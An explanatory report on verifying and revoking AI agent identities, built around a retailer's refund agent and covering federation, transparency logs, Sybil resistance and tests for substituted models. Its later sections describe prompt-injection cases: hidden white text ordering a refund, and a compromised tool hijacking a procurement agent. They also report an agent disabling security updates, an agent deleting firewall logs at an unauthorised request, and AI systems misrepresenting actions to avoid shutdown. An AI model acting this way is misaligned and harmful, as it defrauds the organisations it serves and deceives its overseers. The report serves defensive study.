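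Re-attestation helps the retailer decide which copy is genuine. If the container on host A passes and host B can't produce valid evidence, host B probably has the stolen copy. The thief still obtained the key somehow, so the retailer should replace the container on host A as well. If the container on host A fails, someone may have altered the software, or the verifier's reference values may be out of date.

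Revoking one instance is simple only if it has its own key. In SPIRE's usual arrangement, matching containers on the same machine share a key. With eight refund containers on each machine, revoking one shared key stops eight containers, and blocking their SPIFFE ID stops all forty across all the machines.

The retailer should block renewal at the same moment, or the thief may get a new credential as soon as the old one fails. If the intruder is on host A, banning that machine's SPIRE daemon is better than deleting the refund agent's registration entry, which would eventually stop every honest copy too. The retailer also has to cancel refresh tokens and replace any passwords or API keys the agent could read.

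Access through delegated tokens is the hardest to cut off. If the refund agent exchanged its token for one that the billing agent now holds, revoking the refund agent's token may leave the billing agent's valid. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that cutting off every access token linked to one compromised user may be technically impossible in some systems. An agent that starts other agents creates the same problem. The token server's log should show which tokens it issued along the chain, and the retailer can revoke those or wait for them to expire.

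Isolating host A would not stop a sub-agent running elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the same concern from the NIST workshop and lists containment based on an agent's permissions among the areas needing more work. The Mitiga executive also recommends searching for anything the incident left behind, such as new OAuth applications, published packages or notes for other agents.

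### Passing on revocations with Shared Signals

The payment processor can't act on a revocation until someone tells it. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one system to send security events to another. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved version 1.0 and two companion specifications in September 2025. One, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes to sessions. The other, RISC, covers changes to account security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*.

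For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. The processor subscribes to events from the retailer's identity system.
2. The retailer revokes a session, and its system creates a signed message identifying the session and the change.
3. The system sends the message to the processor, or the processor collects it.
4. The processor checks the signature and ends the session.

After the framework delivers the message, the processor decides what to do with it. The two companies also need to agree on how to identify a single instance, because if the message contained only the shared SPIFFE ID, the processor might block all forty containers. Services that have not subscribed don't receive the message, so short lifetimes remain useful as a fallback.

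Faster sharing also spreads mistakes faster. If the retailer revokes an honest agent by mistake, every subscriber may cut it off within seconds.

### The cost of stopping an honest agent

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping the agent would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping an honest one. Stopping it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

When only 1% of alarms are real, the preventable loss has to be about 100 times the harm from a mistaken response to justify acting on an alarm, but when 47% are real, it only has to be slightly larger than that harm.

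Suppose a thief could take £5,000 before anyone investigates. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being genuine, stopping the agent prevents an expected loss of £50. That justifies pausing one refund container, which might cost £20 in delayed work, but not stopping all forty, which might cost £2,000.

Less disruptive responses make sense for weaker alarms. The processor could ask for fresh proof of possession, lower the refund limit or hold large refunds for a person to approve. Without good records, the retailer may not know which instances are affected and may feel forced to stop them all. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to unnecessary suspension of the whole system.

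Attackers can also exploit automatic shutdowns. Someone with a stolen key could use it conspicuously to make the retailer shut down its own refund service. Stopping the whole role should therefore require a person's approval, unless waiting could cause too large a loss.

### The October 2026 incident practices

US agencies have begun to publish advice on incidents involving agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

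The practices focus on agents that take significant actions without instructions from their operator or an attacker. A thief's use of the refund agent's key would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. According to a summary in National Law Review, actions caused by prompt injection also count as instructed.

Much of the advice would still help the retailer. The summary describes keeping agents away from monitoring logs, pausing similar agents after an incident and revoking any credentials the agent accessed. Before restarting, operators should check that their monitors work and that stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The agencies also suggest canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent is outside its permitted area. A decoy credential that no honest agent has reason to use would produce very few false alarms.

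The Mitiga executive objects that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host and the network) but leave out identity, including OAuth permissions and API tokens. National Law Review's summary lists the same four layers, so the criticism seems accurate about monitoring. But the practices do address identity in other ways, since they include revoking credentials and, according to ExecutiveGov, refer to the NIST and CISA guidance on protecting tokens.

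The omission probably matters less to an AI company testing its own agent, since it can inspect the model and the machine directly. An outside company that the agent reaches can inspect neither, so its best evidence may be its own record of which credential the agent used and what the agent did with it. By the Mitiga executive's count, about half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party.

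## Agents from other organisations, and operators with many identities

Inside the retailer's network, one SPIRE server issues every identity and one team can read every log. But the payment processor didn't issue the refund agent's certificate, can't inspect the retailer's registration entries, and sees only the requests that reach its own servers. The retailer can't see the processor's logs, so if a thief uses a copied key only at the processor, the retailer's records will show nothing unusual.

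The processor therefore has to rely on an issuer it doesn't control. If the processor also deals with unfamiliar agents, it has to work out whether a hundred of them belong to a hundred customers or to one.

### SPIFFE federation

Two organisations with separate trust domains can federate by exchanging trust bundles, which are files of their public keys. Once the processor has the retailer's bundle, it can confirm that the retailer's authority signed the refund agent's certificate. SPIFFE defines this relationship as one-way, so the retailer needs the processor's bundle before its agents can verify the processor's services.

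The processor's administrator starts by entering three settings:

```
Trust domain:    retailer.example
Bundle address:  https://identity.retailer.example/bundle.json
Method:          https_web
```

An ordinary website certificate protects the download with `https_web`, while an SVID protects it with `https_spiffe`. In the second case, the processor must get its first copy of the keys for checking the SVID some other way. Issuers may replace their keys every few weeks or days, so the processor's server then fetches the bundle again at regular intervals, which default to five minutes if the retailer doesn't specify one. SPIFFE's tutorial *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* adds a step in which administrators create registration entries that let particular workloads federate with the other domain.

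The processor must keep each partner's bundle separate. If it pooled the retailer's keys with a rival shop's, the rival's authority could sign a certificate for `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent` and the processor would accept it. A bundle doesn't contain the name of its trust domain, so only the processor's settings link the bundle to the domain. Someone who changed the bundle address in those settings could supply false keys and impersonate any of the retailer's agents. For this reason, SPIFFE warns against sending the settings by email.

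A valid SVID from the retailer shows that the retailer's authority assigned this name to this key, but not how carefully it checked first. The processor is therefore exposed to any weakness in the retailer's checks, such as the automatic registration that gave the trial agent a genuine SVID. The processor can't repeat the checks, because SPIRE's daemon has to run on the same machine as the workload.

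Segat objects that federation in SPIRE trusts an entire domain, and suggests adding token exchange. The processor would check the refund agent's SVID and issue its own token, valid for only one purpose. This would limit what a false refund agent could do, but the processor would still depend on the retailer to tell a false agent from a real one. Segat therefore also proposes remote attestation of individual workloads and a shared, tamper-evident ledger of each domain's keys. Nobody has built the full design. In the meantime, the processor could accept only the refund agent's exact name, cap its refunds and require in the contract that the retailer's entries include an image hash.

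Federation also has to be arranged in advance. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026), an IETF draft, describes how a service could find the keys of a domain it has never dealt with. By design, the draft does not cover whether that domain deserves trust, and a fraudster can publish valid keys for a new domain.

### Web Bot Auth

Agents that browse the public web constantly deal with parties they don't know. Web Bot Auth, another IETF proposal, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can check them against a registered public key. South calls it a "passport for agents". The signature works from any network address, so sites don't have to keep lists of the addresses each AI company uses.

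The key typically belongs to the company that provides the agent. If a shopper sends a browsing agent to a retailer's website to ask about a refund, the retailer can verify which company's service made the request. It doesn't learn which shopper is behind the request or which of the company's many running copies of the agent sent it. SPIFFE federation can be more specific, because the name in an SVID can refer to one role or even one instance, but it requires a relationship with each partner.

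*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't show that a language model is taking part. Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and according to *FP-Agent* (2026), not all browsing agents identify themselves, so the retailer can't treat an unsigned request as evidence that a person sent it. If sites respond by restricting all unsigned requests, they may create the two-tiered web that South describes, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face limits.

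### Agent Trust Infrastructure

With both federation and Web Bot Auth, the receiving organisation learns little about the software behind a signature. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a wider set of checks, grouped into five "planes". Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners, with no authority above them.

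| Plane | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Confirms that the sender signed the request with the key its identifier comes from |
| Trust | Confirms that a partner's authority issued the certificate, for one of its own agents, and that it is still valid |
| Attestation | Compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions |
| Policy | Checks each database read or write against fixed rules |
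| Accountability | Adds each allowed action to a signed log |

Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation of eight organisations, each with five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid. They used two of the organisations for the attack tests. They planned 75 trials for each of 14 attacks, trying five wordings three times each on five language models. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had succeeded.

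| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key requests a student's record | 20% | 100% |
| Someone substitutes a different model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Text in the data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Someone combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
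| Average of all 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The overall average depends on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose, so the individual rows are more informative. ATI stopped every attempt when a plane checked exactly what the attacker had changed. It made no difference to hidden instructions, where the sender's identity and software were both in order. Without ATI, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Two models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93% of the time. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with ATI as without it, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

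The simulation left out much of what makes cooperation between companies difficult. All eight organisations ran in a single process, so no signature crossed a network and no partner was slow to report a stolen key. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. Scores for attacks that no plane addressed varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between configurations, which is a rough measure of the noise. The models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and several generations old by November 2026, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to current agents.

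A more important gap for anyone dealing with outside agents is that the simulation used attestation to check the agent receiving a request, not the caller. The software that Nguyen and Husain released lets an organisation check the model, tools and prompt of a caller from elsewhere, but the perfect scores for substituted models and altered prompts don't measure how well the processor could check the retailer's agent. The caller's own host also supplies the report, so a dishonest host could report the approved prompt while running another.

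### One name, two keys

ATI rejects a certificate if one organisation's authority has issued it for another organisation's agent, but it can't stop an authority from misusing its own names. Suppose an intruder controls the retailer's certificate authority. The real refund agent has key K1, and the intruder issues a second certificate that gives the same name to key K2. The payment processor deals with K1 and a delivery company deals with K2. Both certificates are valid, and neither company has seen anything inconsistent.

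The two companies might ask to see the retailer's record of the certificates it has issued. The intruder could then do what security engineers call equivocation, showing the processor a record that contains only K1 and the delivery company a record that contains only K2.

A signed log like ATI's, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, doesn't prevent equivocation. Anyone with the signing key can write two complete logs, and each will pass every check. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that someone who stole the key could construct a false but valid history. They suggest outside witnesses as one remedy but did not build any.

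### Public logs and the people who watch them

Websites had the same problem. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google's domains. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit certificates to public, append-only logs. Major browsers now reject a public website's certificate unless it comes with signed evidence of logging.

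Each log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄:

root = H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) )

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and anyone can recalculate the root from those and the entry. This proof takes only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

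If the processor and the delivery company accepted only logged certificates, the intruder would have to log K2, and the retailer could find it there. The intruder might persuade the log's operator to keep two versions, one for each company. Each version would have its own signed root, and two different roots for a log of the same size would prove that the operator had cheated. But the companies would discover this only if they or independent witnesses compared the roots.

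An entry can appear in the log without being legitimate. The retailer has to watch for certificates in its own name, because it knows which ones it meant to issue. If the retailer is dishonest, its partners have to watch instead, and they can only look for entries that break a published rule, such as two live keys for one instance.

Short-lived certificates would make this tedious, since SPIRE creates about 240 keys a day for the refund agent and nearly all of them would be legitimate. The retailer could log only its authority's signing keys, which change far less often. That would expose a false trust bundle but not K2, which the genuine authority signed. Logging every certificate would be worthwhile mainly for agents that can do serious damage.

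### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent participants. Each identity may have its own key and appear in only one place, so a search for duplicates finds nothing.

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He assumed a network whose members know one another only through messages, with no central authority to vouch for anyone. A member who wants to know whether two identities belong to different participants can set each of them a task, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass as

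⌊ρ⌋ identities,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A hundred times the computing power allows a hundred identities.

This limit holds only if the member tests everyone at the same time. If it tests one identity on Monday and another on Tuesday, the same computer can pass both tests, and the attacker can add identities indefinitely. Requiring *q* existing members to vouch for each new one doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with *q* false identities can use them to admit any number of others.

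Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. Those assumptions look even less realistic for agents, because an honest agent may run in one small container while an attacker can rent thousands of machines for an hour.

The processor and its partners have authorities that issue identities, so Douceur's assumptions don't apply to them. But attestation authorities identify workloads, not the people behind them. A thousand agents could each present a valid SVID and a hardware report from a genuine chip running approved software, and every statement in those reports could be true even if one person rented all the machines. Two AMD servers, each running about 500 confidential virtual machines, would be enough. The person could also set up many trust domains to make the agents appear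 to come from different organisations.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume in the threat model of *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. They propose tying each agent's actions to a responsible person.

### A false reputation and four remedies

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, give an example of a faked reputation. An agent looks up how an unfamiliar counterparty's past dealings went. The counterparty has registered many other identities, which all report good experiences with it.

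Suppose the refund agent is choosing an outside agent to read customers' photographs, and one candidate has 1,000 reviews. The candidate's operator controls 950 of the reviewers, all of whom left positive reviews. The other 50 reviewers are real customers, and 20 of them were satisfied.

| How the service counts reviews | Positive | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each agent | 970 | 1,000 | 97% |
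| One for each operator | 21 | 51 | 41% |

Agents can far outnumber their operators. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents each. A reputation system that gave each agent a vote would be easy to manipulate, though running 88 agents isn't an attack in itself.

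**Binding agents to an operator** is the most direct remedy and makes the second row of the table possible, but somebody has to verify the operators. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. An operator could also set up shell companies or pay other people to register agents. Binding doesn't help if an attacker hijacks real customers' agents, because the operators really are different.

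**Proof of personhood** gives each person at most one root credential. It would stop the photograph reader's operator from inventing 950 people. Reid and colleagues compare it to websites' checks of identity documents, phone numbers and bank cards, which they say are not easy to scale. People can sell or lend their credentials. Proof of personhood also doesn't fit companies well, because a firm with 950 employees could get 950 credentials and review itself.

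**Charging for each identity** works if the total fees exceed what the attacker stands to gain. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from Ethereum, a blockchain that charges for computation in units called gas. Creating one type of programmable account took 381,489 units, about 18 times as many as a simple payment. If a unit cost a billionth of an ether and an ether cost $3,000, each account would cost about $1.14. At that price, 950 reviewers would cost about $1,090, which one good contract could cover. A retailer that replaced forty containers every ten minutes and bought an account for each would spend about $6,600 a day. Charging for each operator or long-lived role therefore makes more sense than charging for each instance.

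**Statistical clustering** looks for identities that seem to belong together, perhaps because they registered in the same minute and review only one another. It needs no central authority, and nobody has to reveal their name. But honest agents may also look alike, because they often use the same model, software and cloud provider, and an attacker can vary these and other details to make its identities look unrelated. The reputation service would do better to investigate the reviewers in a cluster than to delete them automatically.

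For the photograph reader, the refund agent's best protection is probably to count verified operators and give little weight to everyone else. This disadvantages new or anonymous operators with honest opinions, but an attacker can imitate them most easily.

### Many reports from one source

Even reviewers with different operators may not provide independent evidence, since fifty agents might all have read the same press release. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to what the recipient already has, whoever wrote it.

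Suppose two agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both agents answer yes. If the second agent copied the first, the chance that yes is right is still 70%. If the agents worked independently, it rises to

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

The recipient sees the same two answers in both cases. Bara's theorem shows that no rule based only on the answers and their usual accuracy can be right both times. The best compromise is about 77%, which is wrong by seven percentage points in each case. To do better, the recipient has to know where the answers came from.

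Bara also tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Bara combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time.

| Estimates | Separate memos | How often the range was right if Bara treated the estimates as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% |
| 32 | 1 | 26% |
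| 16 | 16 | 93% |

When 32 estimates came from one memo, the range became far too narrow because the calculation counted repeated information as new evidence. A method that accounted for the shared memo was right at least 85% of the time.

Bara also tried a filter that clustered reports with similar wording, but the number of clusters depended more on how the reports were written than on how many real sources there were. Changing the writing altered the average number of clusters by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by only 0.04, which could have been chance. The experiment used one model and artificial memos, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. A reputation service could therefore ask each reviewer for a signed receipt from the transaction it is reviewing.

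### Privacy and China's split-knowledge design

Most of these defences require people to give up some privacy. If every agent carried its operator's name, a shopper's agent would reveal the shopper's identity to every website it visited. Pooled logs can reveal which companies do business together, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI lacks comprehensive controls for this. Public logs expose even more. A retailer that registered a `store-closure-agent` in one would reveal its plans to competitors and staff.

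*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that tries to keep operators traceable without identifying them to the services their agents use. The system divides the information this requires between the Ministry of Public Security and the State Information Center, a body under the state planning agency.

1. A person proves their identity to the ministry's online service, which includes a face check. The ministry sends the center a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name.
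2. The person registers an agent's public key with the center, which records it under the reference number and issues a credential.
3. The agent uses the credential to show services that a verified person is responsible for it.
4. If a legal authority wants to trace the agent, it compels the center to supply the reference number, then compels the ministry to supply the name for that number.

| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
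|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person has |
| Center | The reference number and the agents | The person's name |
| Service | The agent, and that it has a verified owner | The name and the reference number |

A data leak at a service or at either agency would not by itself connect an agent to a name. He and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on institutions rather than cryptography. The Chinese state can compel both agencies, and no technical control would block an improper request. The person being traced is not notified. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to review the whole trace. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic design requiring several parties to contribute before anyone can recover a name would resist abuse better.

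The split therefore offers real protection from companies but very little from the state. He and his colleagues decline to judge whether Chinese courts constrain the authorities enough to justify it. Several of them work for organisations involved in the system. They give no figures on its use because they wrote before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026.

Other Chinese plans are less specific. Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026) reports that a conference in Beijing issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents, but does not connect the codes to the split-knowledge system. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* describes a five-year plan that calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not yet prescribe how to authenticate agents.

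The split-knowledge design also makes Sybil attacks harder for services to detect, because a service can't tell whether two agents have the same owner. The photograph reader's 950 false reviewers would look like 950 unrelated agents with verified owners. He et al. accept that platforms can't effectively ban a person who keeps registering new agents. The center could link the agents by their shared reference number, but it doesn't give that number to services.

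The ministry's service already gives different organisations different reference numbers for the same person. If a reputation service received its own set, it could count each person once without learning any names, and it couldn't use the numbers to match its records with another service's. It could still link all of one person's agents in its own records, which some people would reasonably dislike. An attacker could also pay 950 people to register, and the service would count them all.

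## What a matching identity leaves unproved

Suppose the refund agent sends the payment processor a request to pay a customer £900, and every check succeeds. The name in the message matches the certificate, the hardware report contains the approved measurement, the registry lists the agent, and nobody else is using its key. This establishes which agent sent the request, but not what led it to do so.

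### Hostile text and the confused deputy

The cause could be a letter that the customer attached to a complaint. Near the bottom, a line in white type on a white background tells the agent to refund £900 to a new card. A person wouldn't notice the line, but a language model may read and follow it. The Record gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a screening system to approve the applicant for interview.

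Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one sequence of tokens (here, short pieces of text, not credentials) and predicts what comes next. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates the instructions from the documents. Older programs had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers could fix that by sending commands and data to the database separately.

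The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Developers can train models to favour instructions, or mark which text is data. But NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these methods as overlaying a distinction between instructions and data on technology that doesn't have one.

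The NCSC suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority. The customer can't order the processor to pay £900, but the refund agent can, so the customer only has to mislead the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a larger case. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The log might look like this:

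```
10:02:11   svid=spiffe://buyer.example/procurement-agent   approve-payment   invoice=8841
10:47:30   svid=spiffe://buyer.example/procurement-agent   approve-payment   invoice=8867
```

The attacker caused the second payment, but both entries are accurate and look equally legitimate, which delays discovery. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read just before each payment, including the output of its tools.

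Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering, and point out that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout. Knowing which model an agent uses gives only a rough idea of the risk. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tried eight attacks on 15 language models. Among the models that completed the tests, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half.

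### Tests for a substituted model

The refund agent's container can match its approved hash even when the model it calls on another company's servers is not the one the retailer pays for. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds less obvious ways to save, such as reusing an answer to a similar request or cutting the time a model spends reasoning.

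Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared ways for a customer to detect this.

| Test | What the customer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trains a program to tell two models' writing apart | About 50% accuracy on quantised copies, no better than guessing |
| Identity questions | Asks the model what it is | Less than 5% success in learning its size or whether it was quantised |
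| Distribution test | Compares many answers with answers from a trusted copy | Caught fewer than 20% of substitutions among smaller models |
| Benchmark | Compares exam scores | 78.2% for one large model on a general-knowledge exam, 77.8% for its quantised copy |
| Exact matching | Asks for the model's most likely answer and compares it with a trusted copy's | No exact matches in 100 prompts |
| Token probabilities | Compares the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text | The strongest software test, but many providers withhold the data |

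The text classifier is much better at telling apart entirely different models, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. Quantised copies are harder because they behave so much like the originals.

A dishonest provider can also work around the tests. It could recognise well-known exam questions and send them to the real model, or add a hidden instruction that makes a cheap model give a false name. It can also mix answers from a substitute with those from the real model. The distribution test did better on larger models, but it detected the substitution no more often than chance when quantised copies supplied only 20% of the answers.

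Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, improved on the distribution test. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, they collected one answer from the API and 100 from a trusted copy. They scored every answer by how predictable its wording was to the trusted copy, then ranked the API's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so ranks that bunch together across the 100 prompts show that something has changed.

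The test detected 4-bit copies 39–64% of the time but 8-bit copies only 5–13% of the time, averaged over every level of mixing. Since it wrongly flags an honest provider about 5% of the time, the lowest figure is no better than chance. It detected hidden instructions that remove a model's safeguards 86–90% of the time. However, the test requires a trusted copy of the model on the customer's own machine, which the retailer can't get if the AI company keeps its weights private.

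### A cheaper test for closed models

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test requires only access to the official service. It uses simple multiple-choice questions, such as choosing a colour or number at random, because each model has its own preferences. An auditor asks the official service each of five questions 1,000 times, then asks the relay each one 50 times.

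Suppose one question offers three colours:

| Colour | Official service, 1,000 answers | Relay, 50 answers | Expected from the relay if the models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 600 | 15 | 29.3 |
| Green | 300 | 25 | 15.5 |
| Red | 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

The expected counts come from pooling both sets of answers. A chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected for all six counts, which here gives about 18. With three choices, the probability of a difference at least this large between identical models is about

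exp(−18/2) ≈ 0.0001

The method then combines the probabilities from all five questions, giving most weight to the smallest, since a relay may have disguised itself on some questions but not others.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the test gave the right answer more than 99.5% of the time, for less than five cents an audit. That average is a poor measure of false alarms because 15 of every 16 cases were real substitutions. If honest relays failed 5% of audits, the rate the test aims for, the average could still reach 99.7%. A retailer that audited an honest relay every day would then get about 18 false alarms a year. None of the substitutes was a quantised copy of the claimed model, so the results don't show whether the method can detect one, which was the hardest problem in the earlier tests.

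Substitution seems to be a real problem among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models sold by three such services, and 11 failed an identity test based on their answers. A Google model that scored 84% on a medical exam through the official service scored about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say that resembling another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it. They don't extend their findings to the 14 other resellers they identified.

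If the retailer buys directly from the AI company, even comparing the model's behavior with a reference has limited value, because the reference is the company's own service. The retailer could detect that the model behaves differently from last month, but could not confirm that it was the advertised model to begin with.

### When hardware attestation would settle the question

Attesting the model server could replace these statistical tests. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that runs in a confidential virtual machine, hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to its hardware evidence. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware also signs a statement linking the model, the inputs and the operator's instructions to each output.

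For the retailer, this would settle which weights produced an answer if four conditions held:

1. The server and its GPUs can produce hardware evidence.
2. Someone the retailer trusts has inspected the server's code and can connect it to the measurement.
3. The retailer has a trustworthy hash for the model it is paying for.
4. The evidence covers the answer, or the connection that delivered it.

The second condition matters because attestation identifies code without showing that it is harmless, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. A dishonest server could load one set of weights and report the hash of another. Load-time evidence also still has its usual weaknesses, and physical attacks are still possible.

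The third condition is easy to meet when the retailer is checking a reseller, because the AI company can publish the hash. If the retailer distrusts the AI company itself, a matching hash shows only that the company is running the weights it said it would. *Attestable Audit* describes an auditing program that runs benchmarks on the private weights inside trusted hardware and certifies the scores for that hash, so the retailer learns how the model performed without seeing the weights.

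Song points out that hardware attestation also excludes some AI chips, including Google's TPUs, and proposes using cryptography instead. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes its weights and settings without revealing them, then proves that randomly chosen parts of each answer's computation were correct. If a share *s* of the computation is wrong and the proof covers *k* random samples, the chance of catching it is

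1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Ten samples would have a 99.9% chance of catching a provider that faked half the work, but only a 40% chance of catching one that faked 5%. Song's default settings use many more samples, but guarantee detection only when at least half the computation is wrong. Proofs are also slow. One for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, took 450 seconds on a GPU. The provider can create the proof after sending the answer, but the refund agent would have to act before the proof arrived.

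### The right agent, the wrong request

An agent may be genuine, run the right model and read no hostile input, yet still act on a request from someone who has no right to make it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that might have exposed the employee.

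| Check | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this the company's update agent? | Yes |
| May the agent change these files? | Yes |
| May this employee have the logs deleted? | No |

The first check establishes identity, and the other two concern authorisation. The company made only the first two, so the agent used its own permissions on the employee's behalf.

Kodathala proposes a gateway that also makes the third check and runs on a machine the agent can't control. Each user signs every message with a secret key. When the agent tries to use a tool, the gateway finds the latest verified message in the session and applies the permissions of the person who sent it. If this employee asked the agent to delete the logs, the gateway would block the deletion, whatever the agent had concluded from the request.

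With the gateway in place, none of Kodathala's eight attacks succeeded on any of the 15 models. This is limited evidence of protection, because the rules covered the actions those attacks required. In a separate banking benchmark, the gateway blocked all seven payments or other actions that attackers had prompted, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. In Kodathala's tests, agents that kept their built-in tools bypassed the gateway entirely.

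The gateway also can't check why an authorised person's agent is acting. If a manager who may approve £900 refunds asks the refund agent to handle the customer's letter, the line hidden in the letter takes effect under the manager's authority. Checking the manager's identity would not stop the payment, though a limit on amounts or a ban on refunds to new cards might.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually authorised steps can lead to an outcome nobody approved. The update agent might be allowed to list the company's devices, check which ones lack updates and email reports to a contractor. Together, these permissions would let it send an outsider a list of the company's most vulnerable machines. To prevent that, the company would have to define the task's purpose and check the whole sequence of steps against it.

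### An agent that misbehaves under its own name

An agent's misbehaviour is hardest for identity monitoring to catch when no one has stolen an identity, planted hostile text or made an improper request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down.

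A sceptic could argue from such cases that identity monitoring is of little use:

1. Identity monitoring looks for differences between what an agent claims to be and what is running.
2. An agent that misbehaves under its own name shows no such difference.
3. Identity monitoring therefore can't detect its misbehaviour.
4. The most serious harm from AI agents will come from agents like this.
5. Identity monitoring is therefore of little use against the most serious harm.

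The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of the uptime agent, but a misbehaving agent may not keep to its own identity. If it used another agent's key, started an unregistered copy of itself or moved to an outside server, it would create the evidence a monitor looks for. The third step therefore holds only while the agent keeps to its own identity.

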